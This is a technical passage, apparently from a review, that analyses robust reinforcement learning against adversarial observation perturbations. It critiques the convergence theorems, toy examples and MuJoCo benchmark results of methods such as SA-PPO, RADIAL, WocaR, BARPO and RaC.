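The condition on starting states matters because, without it, poor exploration can trap an agent in a suboptimal policy just as an adversary can. If every run in the X/Y example starts in X, an agent that always plays B never visits Y_A and never learns that A earns 10 there. It keeps earning 6 instead of 10, even with no adversary.

Under attack, the argument about advantages fails even with exploratory starts, because the gradient for each observation adds up the advantages of A in every true state where the adversary shows it. At "always B", the advantage of A is +10 in Y_A, −6 in X and −6 in Y_B. Each state is the starting state in a third of the runs, and the runs that start in X also pass through Y_B. If the adversary shows the same observation throughout, the slope is

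⅓ × 10 − ⅓ × 6 − ⅔ × 6 = −8/3,

which matches the slope of J at p = 0. The large advantage in Y_A is real, but the losses in the other two states outweigh it.

Li and colleagues state in their paper on the tension between optimality and robustness that ordinary and worst-case training both converge to stationary points rather than to global optima. This is the usual guarantee for neural networks. But for tabular policies with exploratory starts, ordinary training reaches the best policy and worst-case training may not, so the statement understates the difference between them.

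### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The same paper proves a convergence theorem for worst-case policy optimisation (Theorem 3.2). Let V(θ) be the average robust return of the policy with weights θ. After K training steps of a suitable size,

(1/K) Σ_k E‖∇V(θ_k)‖² ≤ 4σ√(ΔL/K) + 2Λ²δ/μ.

Δ is the gap between the best attainable robust return and the initial policy's robust return, σ² bounds the noise in the gradient estimates, and L measures how quickly the gradient of V can change. The second term comes from inexact adversaries. It contains the tolerance δ to which the algorithm solves the inner problem, the curvature μ of that problem, and a constant Λ that measures how strongly the alteration affects the policy's gradient.

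The first term shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/2), so a hundred times as many steps reduce it by a factor of 10. This term bounds the squared gradient, so the corresponding bound on the gradient's length falls by a factor of only about 3. The second term does not shrink with K. If the algorithm stops its search for an adversary early, the theorem allows the gradient to stay well above zero however long training lasts.

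A small gradient does not show that the optimality gap is small. In the X/Y example, one softmax policy has a single weight and plays A once in a thousand steps, whatever it observes. The slope of its robust return with respect to that weight is about −0.003, but the return is 2.67 below the best possible.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The proof assumes that the gradient estimates are bounded and change smoothly with the policy's weights and the perturbation. It also assumes that the share of time the agent spends in each state changes smoothly, and that the noise has bounded variance. These assumptions are common, and smooth physics makes some of them plausible for simulated robots.

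The assumption of local strong convexity is much more demanding. It concerns the function

h(ŝ) = Q log π(a | ŝ)/(1 − γ),

where Q is the recorded return after the agent took action a. The adversary tries to make h small. The theorem requires h to curve upwards in every direction by at least μ, throughout the ball of allowed observations, for every state and every action. A function with this shape is a bowl with a single lowest point, and a gradient search finds that point easily. The separate peaks that make real attacks miss the worst observation could not exist.

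If all returns are positive, the assumption cannot hold. With Q > 0, log π(a | ŝ) would have to curve upwards as ŝ varies, and so would π(a | ŝ). Since this must be true of every action, the sum of the probabilities would also curve upwards, which is impossible because the sum is always 1.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can make all the returns negative. In a task without early endings, this does not change which policy is best, but it reverses the assumption, which now requires log π to curve downwards for every action. Because the assumption depends on this arbitrary choice of constant, it does not describe how difficult the task is.

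The assumption fails for the simulated robots even when returns are negative. Hopper's policy maps 11 observed numbers to the mean values of three controls. Because it has more inputs than outputs, a tiny shift of the observation in some direction always leaves the mean action unchanged to first order. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, log π has no curvature in that direction when the action is the mean one, so h is flat in that direction whatever the value of Q.

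The proof also treats a single alteration as the worst for every action. Suppose two actions have positive returns. To reduce h for the first, the adversary must make that action less likely, which makes the second more likely and increases its h. So no alteration can be the worst for both unless the policy ignores alterations.

The proof uses strong convexity to ensure that the strongest adversary changes only gradually as the policy changes, and therefore that the robust return has a smooth gradient. The car in the lane shows what happens when the adversary changes abruptly, although the car's two positions don't form a continuous ball. At the best policy, which steers either way with probability ½, the adversary switches between swapping and not swapping the positions, so the slope of the worst-case reward jumps from +1 to −1. The slope stays at +1 or −1 however close training comes to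 that policy, so a run that converges to it would never show the small gradient that the theorem predicts.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness and strong convexity may not strictly hold for deep networks. They list weaker conditions that could replace these assumptions but don't prove the theorem under them. They also say the theorem is not their main contribution and merely supports the claim that worst-case training ends at stationary points. Without the assumptions, the theorem doesn't guarantee even a stationary point for these agents, but that doesn't mean training escapes poor policies.

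The paper's account of behaviour near stationary points has a similar problem. A further theorem links robustness to flatness, where the return changes little when the policy's weights change. It assumes step sizes of at least 2/λ, where λ is the smallest curvature at the stationary point. Even without noise, such a step overshoots the point and lands at least as far away on the other side. The convergence theorem requires steps no larger than 1/L, and L is at least λ, so no step size satisfies both theorems.

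### A trap without conflicting optimal actions

The X/Y example is not an intrinsic SA-MDP, because the best action in Y_B differs from the best action in the other two states. Li and colleagues constructed an example with two states and two actions in which traps remain even though no allowed alteration changes the optimal action.

In state s₂, the agent earns 0.5 per step whichever action it takes. Action a₁ keeps it in s₂ with probability 0.8, while a₂ sends it back to s₁ with probability 0.99. In s₁, a₁ gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to s₂ with probability 0.3, while a₂ gives −0.1 and leads to s₂ with probability 0.01. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary may show either state as the other. "Always a₁" is the best policy with or without the adversary, because the reward from reaching s₂ and staying there outweighs the larger penalty in s₁. Its average return over the two starting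 states is 1.03, compared with −0.65 for "Always a₂".

"Always a₂" is nevertheless a local optimum under attack. For policies that ignore the observation and play a₁ with probability p, the average return falls from −0.65 at p = 0 to −0.94 at p ≈ 0.34, then rises to 1.03 at p = 1. As in the X/Y example, the adversary can show the same observation at every step, so a policy's return under attack is at most the lower of the returns at its two probabilities. Every policy that plays a₁ with a probability between 0 and 0.63 after at least one observation therefore does worse under attack than "always a₂".

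Ordinary training escapes the local optimum in two stages. The agent first learns to play a₁ in s₂. Once it does so with probability above 0.78, reaching s₂ becomes worth the loss of 0.45 in s₁. Under attack, the agent cannot learn the first stage alone. If it plays a₁ a little more often in s₂, the adversary can make it do the same in s₁, where it loses reward to reach s₂ and then leaves almost at once.

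According to Li and colleagues, training from about a third of the initial policies in this example ends at the poor policy. This figure is plausible, since drawing p uniformly among policies that ignore the observation gives 34%. Training that starts from a policy playing both actions with equal probability reaches the best policy, both here and in the X/Y example. The share of failures depends on the choice of initial policies, so a third is not an estimate of the failure rate for neural networks.

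The paper's Proposition 3.1 measures returns from the worst natural return in the example, −2.09. It shows that the poor policy's return is 1.44 above this baseline, less than half of the best policy's 3.12. The proof shows this only for "always a₂", although the proposition's wording could suggest that it holds for every stationary point of worst-case training. It cannot hold for "always a₁", which is also a stationary point under attack.

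Proposition 3.2 concerns robust policies, whose return no adversary can lower. In the two-state example, these policies form a connected set that splits in two if one policy is removed. That policy plays a₁ with probability about 0.78 after either observation. Li and colleagues conclude that worst-case training tends to have more isolated stationary points.

The barrier to training is the dip in robust return around p = 0.34, not the cut point. The cut point does leave a gap in the set of robust policies, but training can pass through policies that are not robust, so the gap need not stop it. The robust return isn't lowest there either. If the agent ignores its observation and starts with p = 0.5, the robust return rises all the way to p = 1, and training passes through the cut point.

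These examples show that worst-case training can have poor local optima where ordinary training has none, even in an intrinsic SA-MDP. A large network doesn't remove them, because if every small change to the policy lowers its robust return, no small change to the network's weights can raise it. The examples don't show how common these optima are in larger tasks.

### Worst-case training on simulated robots

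For the robot experiments, Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and picked the median one based on natural return and returns under four attacks. They then also attacked this agent with SA-RL and PA-AD. The table compares ordinary training with worst-case training.

| Robot | Natural return, ordinary | Natural return, worst-case | Change | Lowest return under six attacks, ordinary | Lowest return under six attacks, worst-case |
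|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | −32% | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | −55% | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −72% | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −68% | −3,107 | 1,648 |

(The paper reports a 56% fall for Walker2d, but its averages give 55%.) On all four robots, worst-case training raised the lowest return under attack but lowered the natural return.

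On Humanoid, a harder task with 348 observed numbers and 17 controls, it lowered both the natural return, from 5,227 to 551, and the lowest return under four attacks, from 910 to 522. The paper measures robustness by the share of return lost under attack, which was 5% for this agent and 83% for the ordinary agent. By that measure, this agent is more robust. But an agent that has learned almost nothing has little return to lose, so a small relative loss can be a sign of failed training.

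Even if all its assumptions held, the theorem would not cover the training that produced the table, because the experiments use a different adversary. The theorem's algorithm records runs under attack and improves the adversary until it meets the tolerance δ. The algorithm in the experiments records runs without an attack and uses them to estimate the advantage of each action. It then looks for altered observations that make good actions less likely and bad actions more likely. Like the critic-based attack, it relies on values computed as if later observations were true.

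### Traps, tuning or exploration

Li and colleagues attribute the low natural returns to the strongest adversaries, which they say fill the landscape with "deceptive sticky" stationary points. The landscape is the return plotted as a height above the space of policies. Their drawings, captioned as schematic or illustrative, show ordinary training climbing to a high but fragile peak while worst-case training gets stuck in a low, robust region. Only the plot for the two-state example shows returns calculated from an actual task, so the peaks and valleys are a hypothesis for the robots.

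The measurements suggest that better policies exist. When Li and colleagues added the ordinary training loss to the worst-case one, natural returns rose to 3,699 for Hopper, 4,206 for Walker2d, 4,997 for HalfCheetah and about 5,390 for Ant. The lowest return under attack also rose on Hopper and Walker2d, to 1,130 and 2,496, and stayed almost the same on HalfCheetah, but it fell on Ant from 1,648 to 1,185. For the other three robots, the low natural return under worst-case training was therefore not necessary for the robustness it achieved.

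This improvement is consistent with traps, because a different objective has different local optima, but a failure of exploration would explain it equally well. An agent has to discover how to walk before it can learn to walk robustly. Worst-case training penalises the agent for reacting differently to similar observations, which may hide the small differences between joint angles that it needs to find a gait. The ordinary loss would restore that information. If this explanation is right, worst-case training alone is slow or badly informed rather than stuck, and more data might help, though it would not help an agent at a local optimum.

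Tuning is another possible cause. The paper describes a search over the weight of the robust loss relative to the ordinary one, but plain worst-case training has no such weight. Such settings can have a large effect. In the paper's proposed bi-level remedy, changing this weight alone moved Hopper's natural return between 2,151 and 3,684, a wider range than the gap between ordinary and worst-case training on the same robot.

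The training schedule also makes the comparison with the two-state example less direct. In that example, the adversary has its full strength from the first step. On the three smaller robots, the budget ε starts at 0 and reaches its final value only after 732 of 976 training iterations, so early training is almost the same as ordinary training. If a local optimum is responsible, the agent must get stuck in it later, as the budget grows and the objective changes.

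Selecting the median agent hides evidence that could help decide between these explanations. If the initial weights determine whether an agent gets stuck at a poor local optimum, the 17 training runs should split into a good group and a poor one, as the starting policies do in the two-state example. If the settings are bad or the signal is too weak, all 17 should do poorly. The standard deviations in the tables measure variation across 50 episodes of the one selected agent, so they can't show which pattern occurred.

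A more direct test would start worst-case training from a policy that already has high returns with and without attacks, such as the HalfCheetah agent with returns of 5,053 and 4,860. If the agent kept those returns, the good policy would be stable under worst-case training, and training would normally miss it because of where it starts. If the returns fell, local optima could not be the whole explanation, because the training method would be moving the agent away from a good policy. Measuring the gradient at the end of training would show whether an agent has stopped at a stationary point or is still improving slowly.

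## Training against substitutes for the strongest adversary

Every policy has its own strongest adversary, and finding it takes a separate search. Even when that search succeeds, worst-case training can get stuck. Most published methods therefore train with a substitute that is easier to compute, such as a penalty on changes in the policy's behaviour or an adversary with a simpler goal. These substitutes can miss damage that the strongest adversary would do, or count harmless changes as damage.

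### A bound on the damage

Zhang and colleagues based their penalty on a bound from their 2020 paper (Theorem 5). Let V_π(s) be the natural return from state s, V̄_π(s) the robust return, and R_max the largest absolute reward. Then

max_s [V_π(s) − V̄_π(s)] ≤ α · max_s max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max.

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. The return is at most 100, so the loss is too, and the bound is informative only if the largest distance is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005. The car that brakes with probability 0.9 at one position and 0.6 at a neighbouring one has a distance of 0.3, which gives a bound of 5,941. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, the inequality TV ≤ √(KL/2) guarantees a distance below 0.005 only if every allowed alteration moves the average action by less than about a hundredth of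 that spread.

The bound is so loose partly because it has to cover environments where a single mistake can lose all later reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step until its first wrong action, which ends the run. If it never errs on true observations but errs with probability 0.005 at each step under attack, its return falls from 100 to 66.6. If a wrong action loses only that step's reward, the same distance of 0.005 lowers the return by just 0.5. The bound is the same in both cases because α depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward.

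Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a small error in the constant. The proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term, and the corrected constant is 2R_max/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 in the example. They also made a change that matters more, replacing the largest distance over all states with the average over the states the agent visits when it is not under attack. If the agent's behaviour changes completely, but only in a state where it spends a thousandth of its discounted time, the new bound is 20, while the original is 19,802.

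### From the bound to a penalty

The bound suggests making a policy robust by making it smooth, so that it acts almost the same way on all the observations in B(s). Zhang and colleagues penalise the KL divergence, which is easier to compute than total variation. In SA-PPO, their version of the policy-gradient method PPO, training minimises

L_PPO(θ) + κ · average over visited s of [ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of KL(π_θ(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | ŝ)) ].

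The weight κ balances natural return against smoothness. Designers usually choose it by trial and error, because a value as large as α would make the penalty overwhelm the reward. A policy that ignores its observations has a penalty of zero, so a very large κ favours one that acts the same way in every state.

The penalty also applies to changes that do no harm. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and crashes only if it goes straight. On one sensor reading, it goes left with probability 0.8, right with 0.1 and straight with 0.1. On a neighbouring reading, the probabilities for left and right are swapped. The total variation distance between the two action distributions is 0.7, but the car crashes with probability 0.1 on either reading, so the adversary gains nothing by replacing one reading with the other.

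In 2020, the smoothness penalty was a clear advance over adversarial training borrowed from image classification. Zhang and colleagues report that in most environments, adding attacked observations to the training data made training unstable and lowered returns, or made the agent little more robust to strong attacks. On Pong, where the highest possible score is 21, Behzadan and Munir's training had raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5. The smoothness penalty raised the lowest return under attack on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. It also improved the return without an attack in several of the ten environments tested.

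Later tests have been less favourable. A penalty-trained agent's lowest return on Walker2d was 2,468 in the 2020 paper and 2,908 in the 2021 one. It was 997 when Li and colleagues repeated the training in 2025, and 401 in the 2026 tests by Andam and colleagues. The agents, training settings and selection methods differ, so stronger attacks may explain only part of the drop.

### Counting good and bad actions

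RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, takes the value of each action into account. PPO multiplies the advantage of each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. As Andam and colleagues explain, RADIAL computes this ratio with a pessimistic new probability, which is the lowest that any observation in B(s) could give the action if it is better than average, and the highest if it is worse. RADIAL computes these limits by convex relaxation. If an action has probability 0.5 at the true state and between 0.3 and 0.6 elsewhere in B(s), RADIAL uses 0.3 when the action is better than average and 0.6 when it is worse.

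RADIAL treats each action separately, so it can combine limits that no single observation produces. In the obstacle example, left and right are both better than average, and the lowest probability of each is 0.1. RADIAL counts each at 0.1, although every reading gives them a combined probability of 0.9. RADIAL also takes its advantages from runs without an attack, so like the critic-based attack, it assumes later observations will be true.

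WocaR, which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, drops that assumption. It trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case value Q_wc(s, a), the return from taking action a now if the adversary interferes from the next step on. The training target is

R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ of Q_wc(s′, a′),

where a′ ranges over the actions that some observation in B(s′) could make the agent take. WocaR needs no attacked runs, because convex relaxation provides this set of actions. Training then makes actions with high worst-case values more likely.

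The car that could skid into a ditch shows the difference. With true observations, driving fast on the open road is worth slightly more than driving slowly. When the adversary can make the open road and the bend look alike, driving fast is worth 5.7, but driving slowly is worth 2 + 0.9 × 5.7 = 7.1. WocaR therefore shifts the car towards driving slowly on the open road. If it drives slowly everywhere, it earns 20 whatever the adversary shows it.

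WocaR also uses the smoothness penalty but weights it by the difference between the state's value and the lowest worst-case value of any action there. This concentrates the penalty on states where a wrong action could be catastrophic.

### Why the largest error matters

CAR-DQN, which produced the BankHeist and RoadRunner scores in the discussion of intrinsic SA-MDPs, trains agents that estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Training reduces the agent's Bellman error, the difference between its estimate Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). Ordinary training reduces the average squared error over recorded states. CAR-DQN aims to reduce the largest error instead, because an adversary can seek out the few states where the estimate is badly wrong.

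Suppose the state is a number between −1 and 1, drawn afresh at every step. Action A always gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0, and γ = 0.9. The correct values are 10 for A and 9 for B in every state. A network estimates both values correctly except in ten intervals of width 0.0002, centred at −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9, where it gives B a value of 11. These intervals make up a thousandth of all states, so the average Bellman error for B is only about 0.003, and the agent's natural return is 9.99. But from any true state, an adversary with a budget of 0.1 can show the agent a state in one of these intervals. The agent then always plays B, so its robust return is 0.

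A limit on the largest error rules this out. If no Bellman error exceeds δ, every estimate is within δ/(1 − γ) of the correct value. In the example, the two actions' values differ by 1, so if δ is below 0.05, each estimate is off by less than 0.5 and the agent prefers A on every observation. If γ were 0.99, an estimate could be off by up to 100δ, so the same guarantee would require δ below 0.005. Training cannot check every state of a large task, so it has to search for the largest error, and that search can fail, just as a search for an attack can.

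### An adversary that maximises change

Li and colleagues proposed BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation) as a remedy for the poor results of worst-case training. It keeps the bi-level form but gives the adversary a different goal:

max over θ of V(π_θ ∘ ν_θ), where ν_θ(s) maximises KL(π_θ(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | ŝ)) over ŝ ∈ B(s).

The MAD attack uses this adversary, which picks the same altered observations as SA-PPO's penalty. SA-PPO penalises the change in behaviour, while BARPO maximises the return that the agent earns when it acts on those observations. BARPO therefore doesn't discourage the car in the obstacle example from passing on the right instead of the left, because both routes earn the same return.

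Li and colleagues support this choice of adversary with Theorem 4.1, which concerns a different one. Take an adversary that starts at the true state and lowers the return by K gradient steps. Let ϑ be the total displacement of the observation, and suppose that the KL divergence it causes is small. The theorem gives

damage ≥ 2δ/(λ_max(F) K) · KL + a remainder of order KL^{3/2}.

Here δ is a margin by which the step sizes stay below the limit set by the curvature of the return, and F measures how sensitive the action distribution is to the observation. With such step sizes, each step lowers the return by at least δ times its squared length. The squared lengths of the K steps add up to at least |ϑ|²/K, so the return falls by at least δ|ϑ|²/K in total. The bound follows because, for small displacements, KL is at most about ½λ_max(F)|ϑ|².

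By the theorem, then, an adversary that is already trying to do damage does damage at least proportional to the change in behaviour it causes. The proof does not cover the adversary that maximises KL, so it does not show that this adversary is nearly the strongest, or even that it does any damage. The guarantee also weakens as the number of steps K grows, although more steps should make the attack stronger. Close to the true state, KL grows with the square of the displacement, whereas damage usually grows in proportion to the displacement. The direction in which behaviour changes fastest also need not be the most harmful.

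### Which optima survive

In an intrinsic SA-MDP, the best policy of the ordinary MDP acts optimally on any observation the adversary may show, whatever the adversary's goal. It therefore still earns the ordinary MDP's optimal return when another adversary replaces the strongest one. No policy can earn more than this against any adversary, so the same policy also maximises BARPO's objective.

Outside intrinsic SA-MDPs, the best policy for BARPO's objective can perform very badly. The car that must steer back towards the middle of its lane can be in either of two positions, which have different optimal actions. Whenever the policy acts differently in the two positions, the KL-maximising adversary shows it each one in place of the other. A policy that always steers the wrong way for the position it sees therefore steers correctly under this adversary and earns the maximum of 10. Its natural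 and robust returns are both 0, although choosing each direction with equal probability would guarantee 5.

Fragile policies can also be optimal for BARPO in an intrinsic SA-MDP. Suppose a car must steer at least 5 degrees to either side to avoid an obstacle, and its sensor can give three readings. The policy steers 10 degrees left on reading 1, 10 degrees right on reading 2 and straight ahead on reading 3, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The same steering angles are best in all three states. Reading 3 never occurs without an attack, but the adversary can show any of the three. When the true reading is 1, the KL divergence is 10²/2 = 50 for showing reading 3 and 20²/2 = 200 for showing reading 2. The KL-maximising adversary therefore shows reading 2, and the car passes the obstacle on the other side. The strongest adversary shows reading 3, and the car crashes. This policy is practically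 optimal for both BARPO and ordinary training. BARPO never corrects the policy's response to reading 3 because its adversary never shows that reading.

BARPO removes the trap in Li and colleagues' two-state example. Since each state can appear only as itself or as the other one, the KL-maximising adversary always swaps them unless the policy treats both alike. BARPO's objective is then the natural return with the two observations swapped, and ordinary training has no trap in this example. Starting from "always a₂", the agent learns to play a₁ when it sees s₁, because the true state is then s₂. Once it does so with probability above 0.78, it also learns to play a₁ when it sees s₂, and it ends at the best policy. On the way, its natural return falls from −0.65 to about −1.8. This fall is possible because BARPO maximises neither the natural nor the robust return.

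### The missing part of the gradient

The outer gradient of a bi-level problem has two parts. Changing θ changes the return directly, and it also changes the adversary's answer, which changes the return again:

dV/dθ = ∂V/∂θ + (∂ν/∂θ) · ∂V/∂ν.

Computing ∂ν/∂θ requires second derivatives of the KL divergence. Li and colleagues drop the gradient term that contains ∂ν/∂θ and treat the altered observations as fixed during each policy update.

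In worst-case training, dropping it usually makes no difference. The strongest adversary already minimises the return, so a small change in its answer has no first-order effect on the return, provided that only one answer is strongest. BARPO's adversary maximises something else, so a small change in its answer can raise or lower the return. The algorithm therefore doesn't follow the exact gradient of BARPO's objective, and may stop at a point that isn't a stationary point of that objective.

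### BARPO's results

In their experiments, Li and colleagues used Langevin steps to find the altered observations and added the ordinary training objective to BARPO's, with a tuned weight. The table gives each method's natural return followed by its lowest return under six attacks, for the median of 17 training runs.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
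| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO's lowest return was higher than the other methods' on every robot, and its natural return was either above that of ordinary training or within 7% of it. Its lead over SA-PPO on Hopper is only 54 points, too small to mean much over 50 episodes per attack. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, the best agents from the same group's earlier 2025 paper did better still, with lowest returns of 1,990, 4,860 and 3,197. Those agents come from the best setting for each robot, which is a more generous choice than a median run, so the comparison doesn't show that the older method is better.

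Another experiment separates the effect of the new adversary from that of the added ordinary objective. The figures for BARPO without that objective are approximate because they come from the percentage gains that Li and colleagues report.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Worst-case, with ordinary objective | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,090 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
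| KL-maximising adversary | 3,680 / 1,040 | 4,270 / 3,470 | 3,610 / 3,330 | 3,640 / 2,650 |
| KL-maximising adversary, with ordinary objective | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

When neither version used the ordinary objective, changing the adversary raised the natural return by at least 75% on every robot and roughly tripled the lowest return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. When both did, the change nearly tripled the lowest return on HalfCheetah and more than doubled it on Ant, but raised it by only 19% on Hopper and 8% on Walker2d. Most of BARPO's robustness on HalfCheetah and Ant therefore comes from its adversary. Adding the ordinary objective to BARPO mainly improved natural returns, but it cut the lowest return on Walker2d from about 3,470 to 2,699.

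Li and colleagues attribute these gains to a weaker adversary that leaves fewer traps in the landscape. The experiments are also consistent with BARPO's adversary being the stronger one. In place of the true strongest adversary, their worst-case training used one that relies on values computed as if later observations were true. In their tests of ordinary agents, the critic-based attack, which relies on such values, did less damage on all four robots than the MAD attack, which maximises KL divergence. Running both training adversaries against the same agents would show which one does more damage.

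### Learning the weight of the penalty

SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR all add a robustness term with a fixed weight to the ordinary objective. Andam and colleagues ask why adding SA-PPO's smoothness penalty to RADIAL or WocaR helps, and how to set the weight without a search.

For RADIAL, they derive a new bound on the loss from an attack:

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)] + α_A · E[TV(π, π_wc)].

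J is the average return, and π_wc is the policy merged with its strongest adversary. In the first expectation, the states come from runs without an attack and the actions from π_wc. The first term, which is RADIAL's objective, would equal the loss exactly if the states came from attacked runs. The second term, a smoothness penalty, covers the error from using states from runs without an attack, which is a good reason to combine the two methods. The constant α_A can be even larger than α because it contains the largest advantage instead of the largest reward.

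The corresponding result for WocaR explains less, because it does not show that WocaR's objective reduces the loss. It bounds the loss by −X plus twice the smoothness term, where X is the average worst-case advantage of the agent's actions, divided by 1 − γ. But X equals the loss, by a standard identity that Andam and colleagues use in one of their proofs. The bound therefore becomes loss ≤ −loss + 2 × smoothness term, which is just the corrected version of Theorem 5. A better argument for WocaR is that it raises the worst-case return with each update, and another theorem by Andam and colleagues gives a lower bound on that improvement.

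Their proposed training methods, called RaC (robustness as a constraint), maximise the natural return subject to a limit on robustness. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial require that an upper bound C on the loss stay below a fraction η of the current return. After each batch of runs, the weight λ of the robustness term changes by

λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − η|J|)),

where ν is a learning rate. The weight rises while the bound exceeds the tolerance and falls once it drops below it. RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next. All three methods leave out the terms for the change between successive policies. They also rescale the gradients of the return and the constraint to the same length, so that constants such as α do not dominate the update.

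The tolerance η does not work as a literal limit on the loss. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and a return of 50, a tolerance of 20% would require an average total variation distance below 10/20,000 = 0.0005. If training cannot reach a distance that small, λ keeps rising. In the tests, RaC-SA agents under attack lost 53% of their return on Hopper, where the tolerance was 20%, and 33% on Walker2d, where it was 10%. On HalfCheetah, they lost 4% with a tolerance of 50%.

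Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. The table gives natural returns followed by the lowest returns under attack.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR with smoothness penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
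| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with smoothness penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| Smoothness penalty alone | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |

Adding the smoothness penalty raised the lowest return of both RADIAL and WocaR on all three robots. The published version of WocaR already includes a weighted form of that penalty, so the very low returns of WocaR without the penalty are weak evidence of how the published method performs.

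The benefit of learning the weight is less consistent. RaC-SA has the best result on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Radial has the best on the other two robots. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the best RaC method leads the best fixed-weight combination by less than 5%. RaC-Radial did worse on HalfCheetah than RADIAL with or without the penalty, and RaC-Mono did much worse on Walker2d than the WocaR combination. The designer must still tune η. With a tolerance of 10% instead of 20%, RaC-Radial's return on HalfCheetah under one type of attack dropped from 4,680 to 888.

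Two choices in the evaluation could affect these comparisons. Natural returns were the first criterion for choosing each method's agent, which may have favoured weak penalties among the fixed-weight methods. The reported returns are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. An agent that fell over at once in a quarter of its runs and earned 5,000 in the rest would have an interquartile mean of 5,000 but an expected return of at most 3,750.

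### Estimating attacked returns from ordinary runs

In their other 2026 paper, Andam and colleagues propose adversarial importance sampling (Advis), which estimates the return under attack from runs recorded without one. Importance sampling gives more weight to the runs that would be more common under a different policy. The weight of a run is the product, over its steps, of

π_wc(a | s)/π_old(a | s),

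where π_old is the policy that recorded the run and π_wc is an approximation of the same policy under attack. The weighted average of the recorded returns then estimates the attacked return. Advis needs no extra runs and no second network, and because the weights multiply over successive steps, it can take account of mistakes that only become costly later.

Training can maximise the estimated return under attack, minimise the squared difference between that return and the natural one, or penalise the difference only when the attacked return is lower.

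The main difficulty is variance. Suppose an agent chooses correctly with probability 0.9, and an attack reduces this to 0.1. Over ten steps, a run with no mistakes has a weight of (1/9)¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The typical attacked run contains nine mistakes, but only about nine in a billion ordinary runs contain exactly nine, so a batch of a few thousand would almost never include one. If the agent never makes the mistake on true observations, no weighting of ordinary runs can be used to estimate how much the mistake would reduce its reward.

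Andam and colleagues reduce the variance by raising the attack budget gradually, which keeps π_wc close to π_old early in training. They also weight each reward using only the steps that led to it, or divide by the sum of the weights. Finally, they split runs into shorter windows, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves out damage that appears only after a window ends.

Advis also has the same problem as RADIAL, because it uses the same formula for π_wc. In the obstacle example, the formula assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of left, right and straight on. These add up to 0.3 instead of 1, so they don't form a valid policy. With positive returns and no correction for the sum of the weights, each step would multiply the estimate by 0.3 on average, even though swapping the readings does no harm. Andam and colleagues describe their estimators as unbiased or consistent, but these properties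 hold only if π_wc is a valid policy.

Andam and colleagues report that, on the MuJoCo robots, Advis had better worst-case returns than existing methods and trained more efficiently. Their comparison of RaC with other methods leaves out Advis, and neither comparison includes BARPO, so there is no common test for ranking the three.

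## What can be certified, and what cannot

A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every allowed perturbation, including those that no attack has tried. It can concern a single action, the return of one policy, or the best return that any policy could achieve.

| Certificate | What it proves | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Action certificate | In this state, no allowed observation changes the agent's action | Neural networks that choose from a short list of actions |
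| Return certificate | The policy's robust return is at least a given number | Small SA-MDPs, runs with an action certificate at every step, and agents that add noise to their observations |
| Optimality certificate | No policy's robust return is higher by more than a given amount | Small SA-MDPs, and tasks where the agent already earns close to the highest possible return |

An action certificate doesn't show that the action is good. A car that always brakes has a certificate in every state, because no observation changes what it does.

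### Certifying one action

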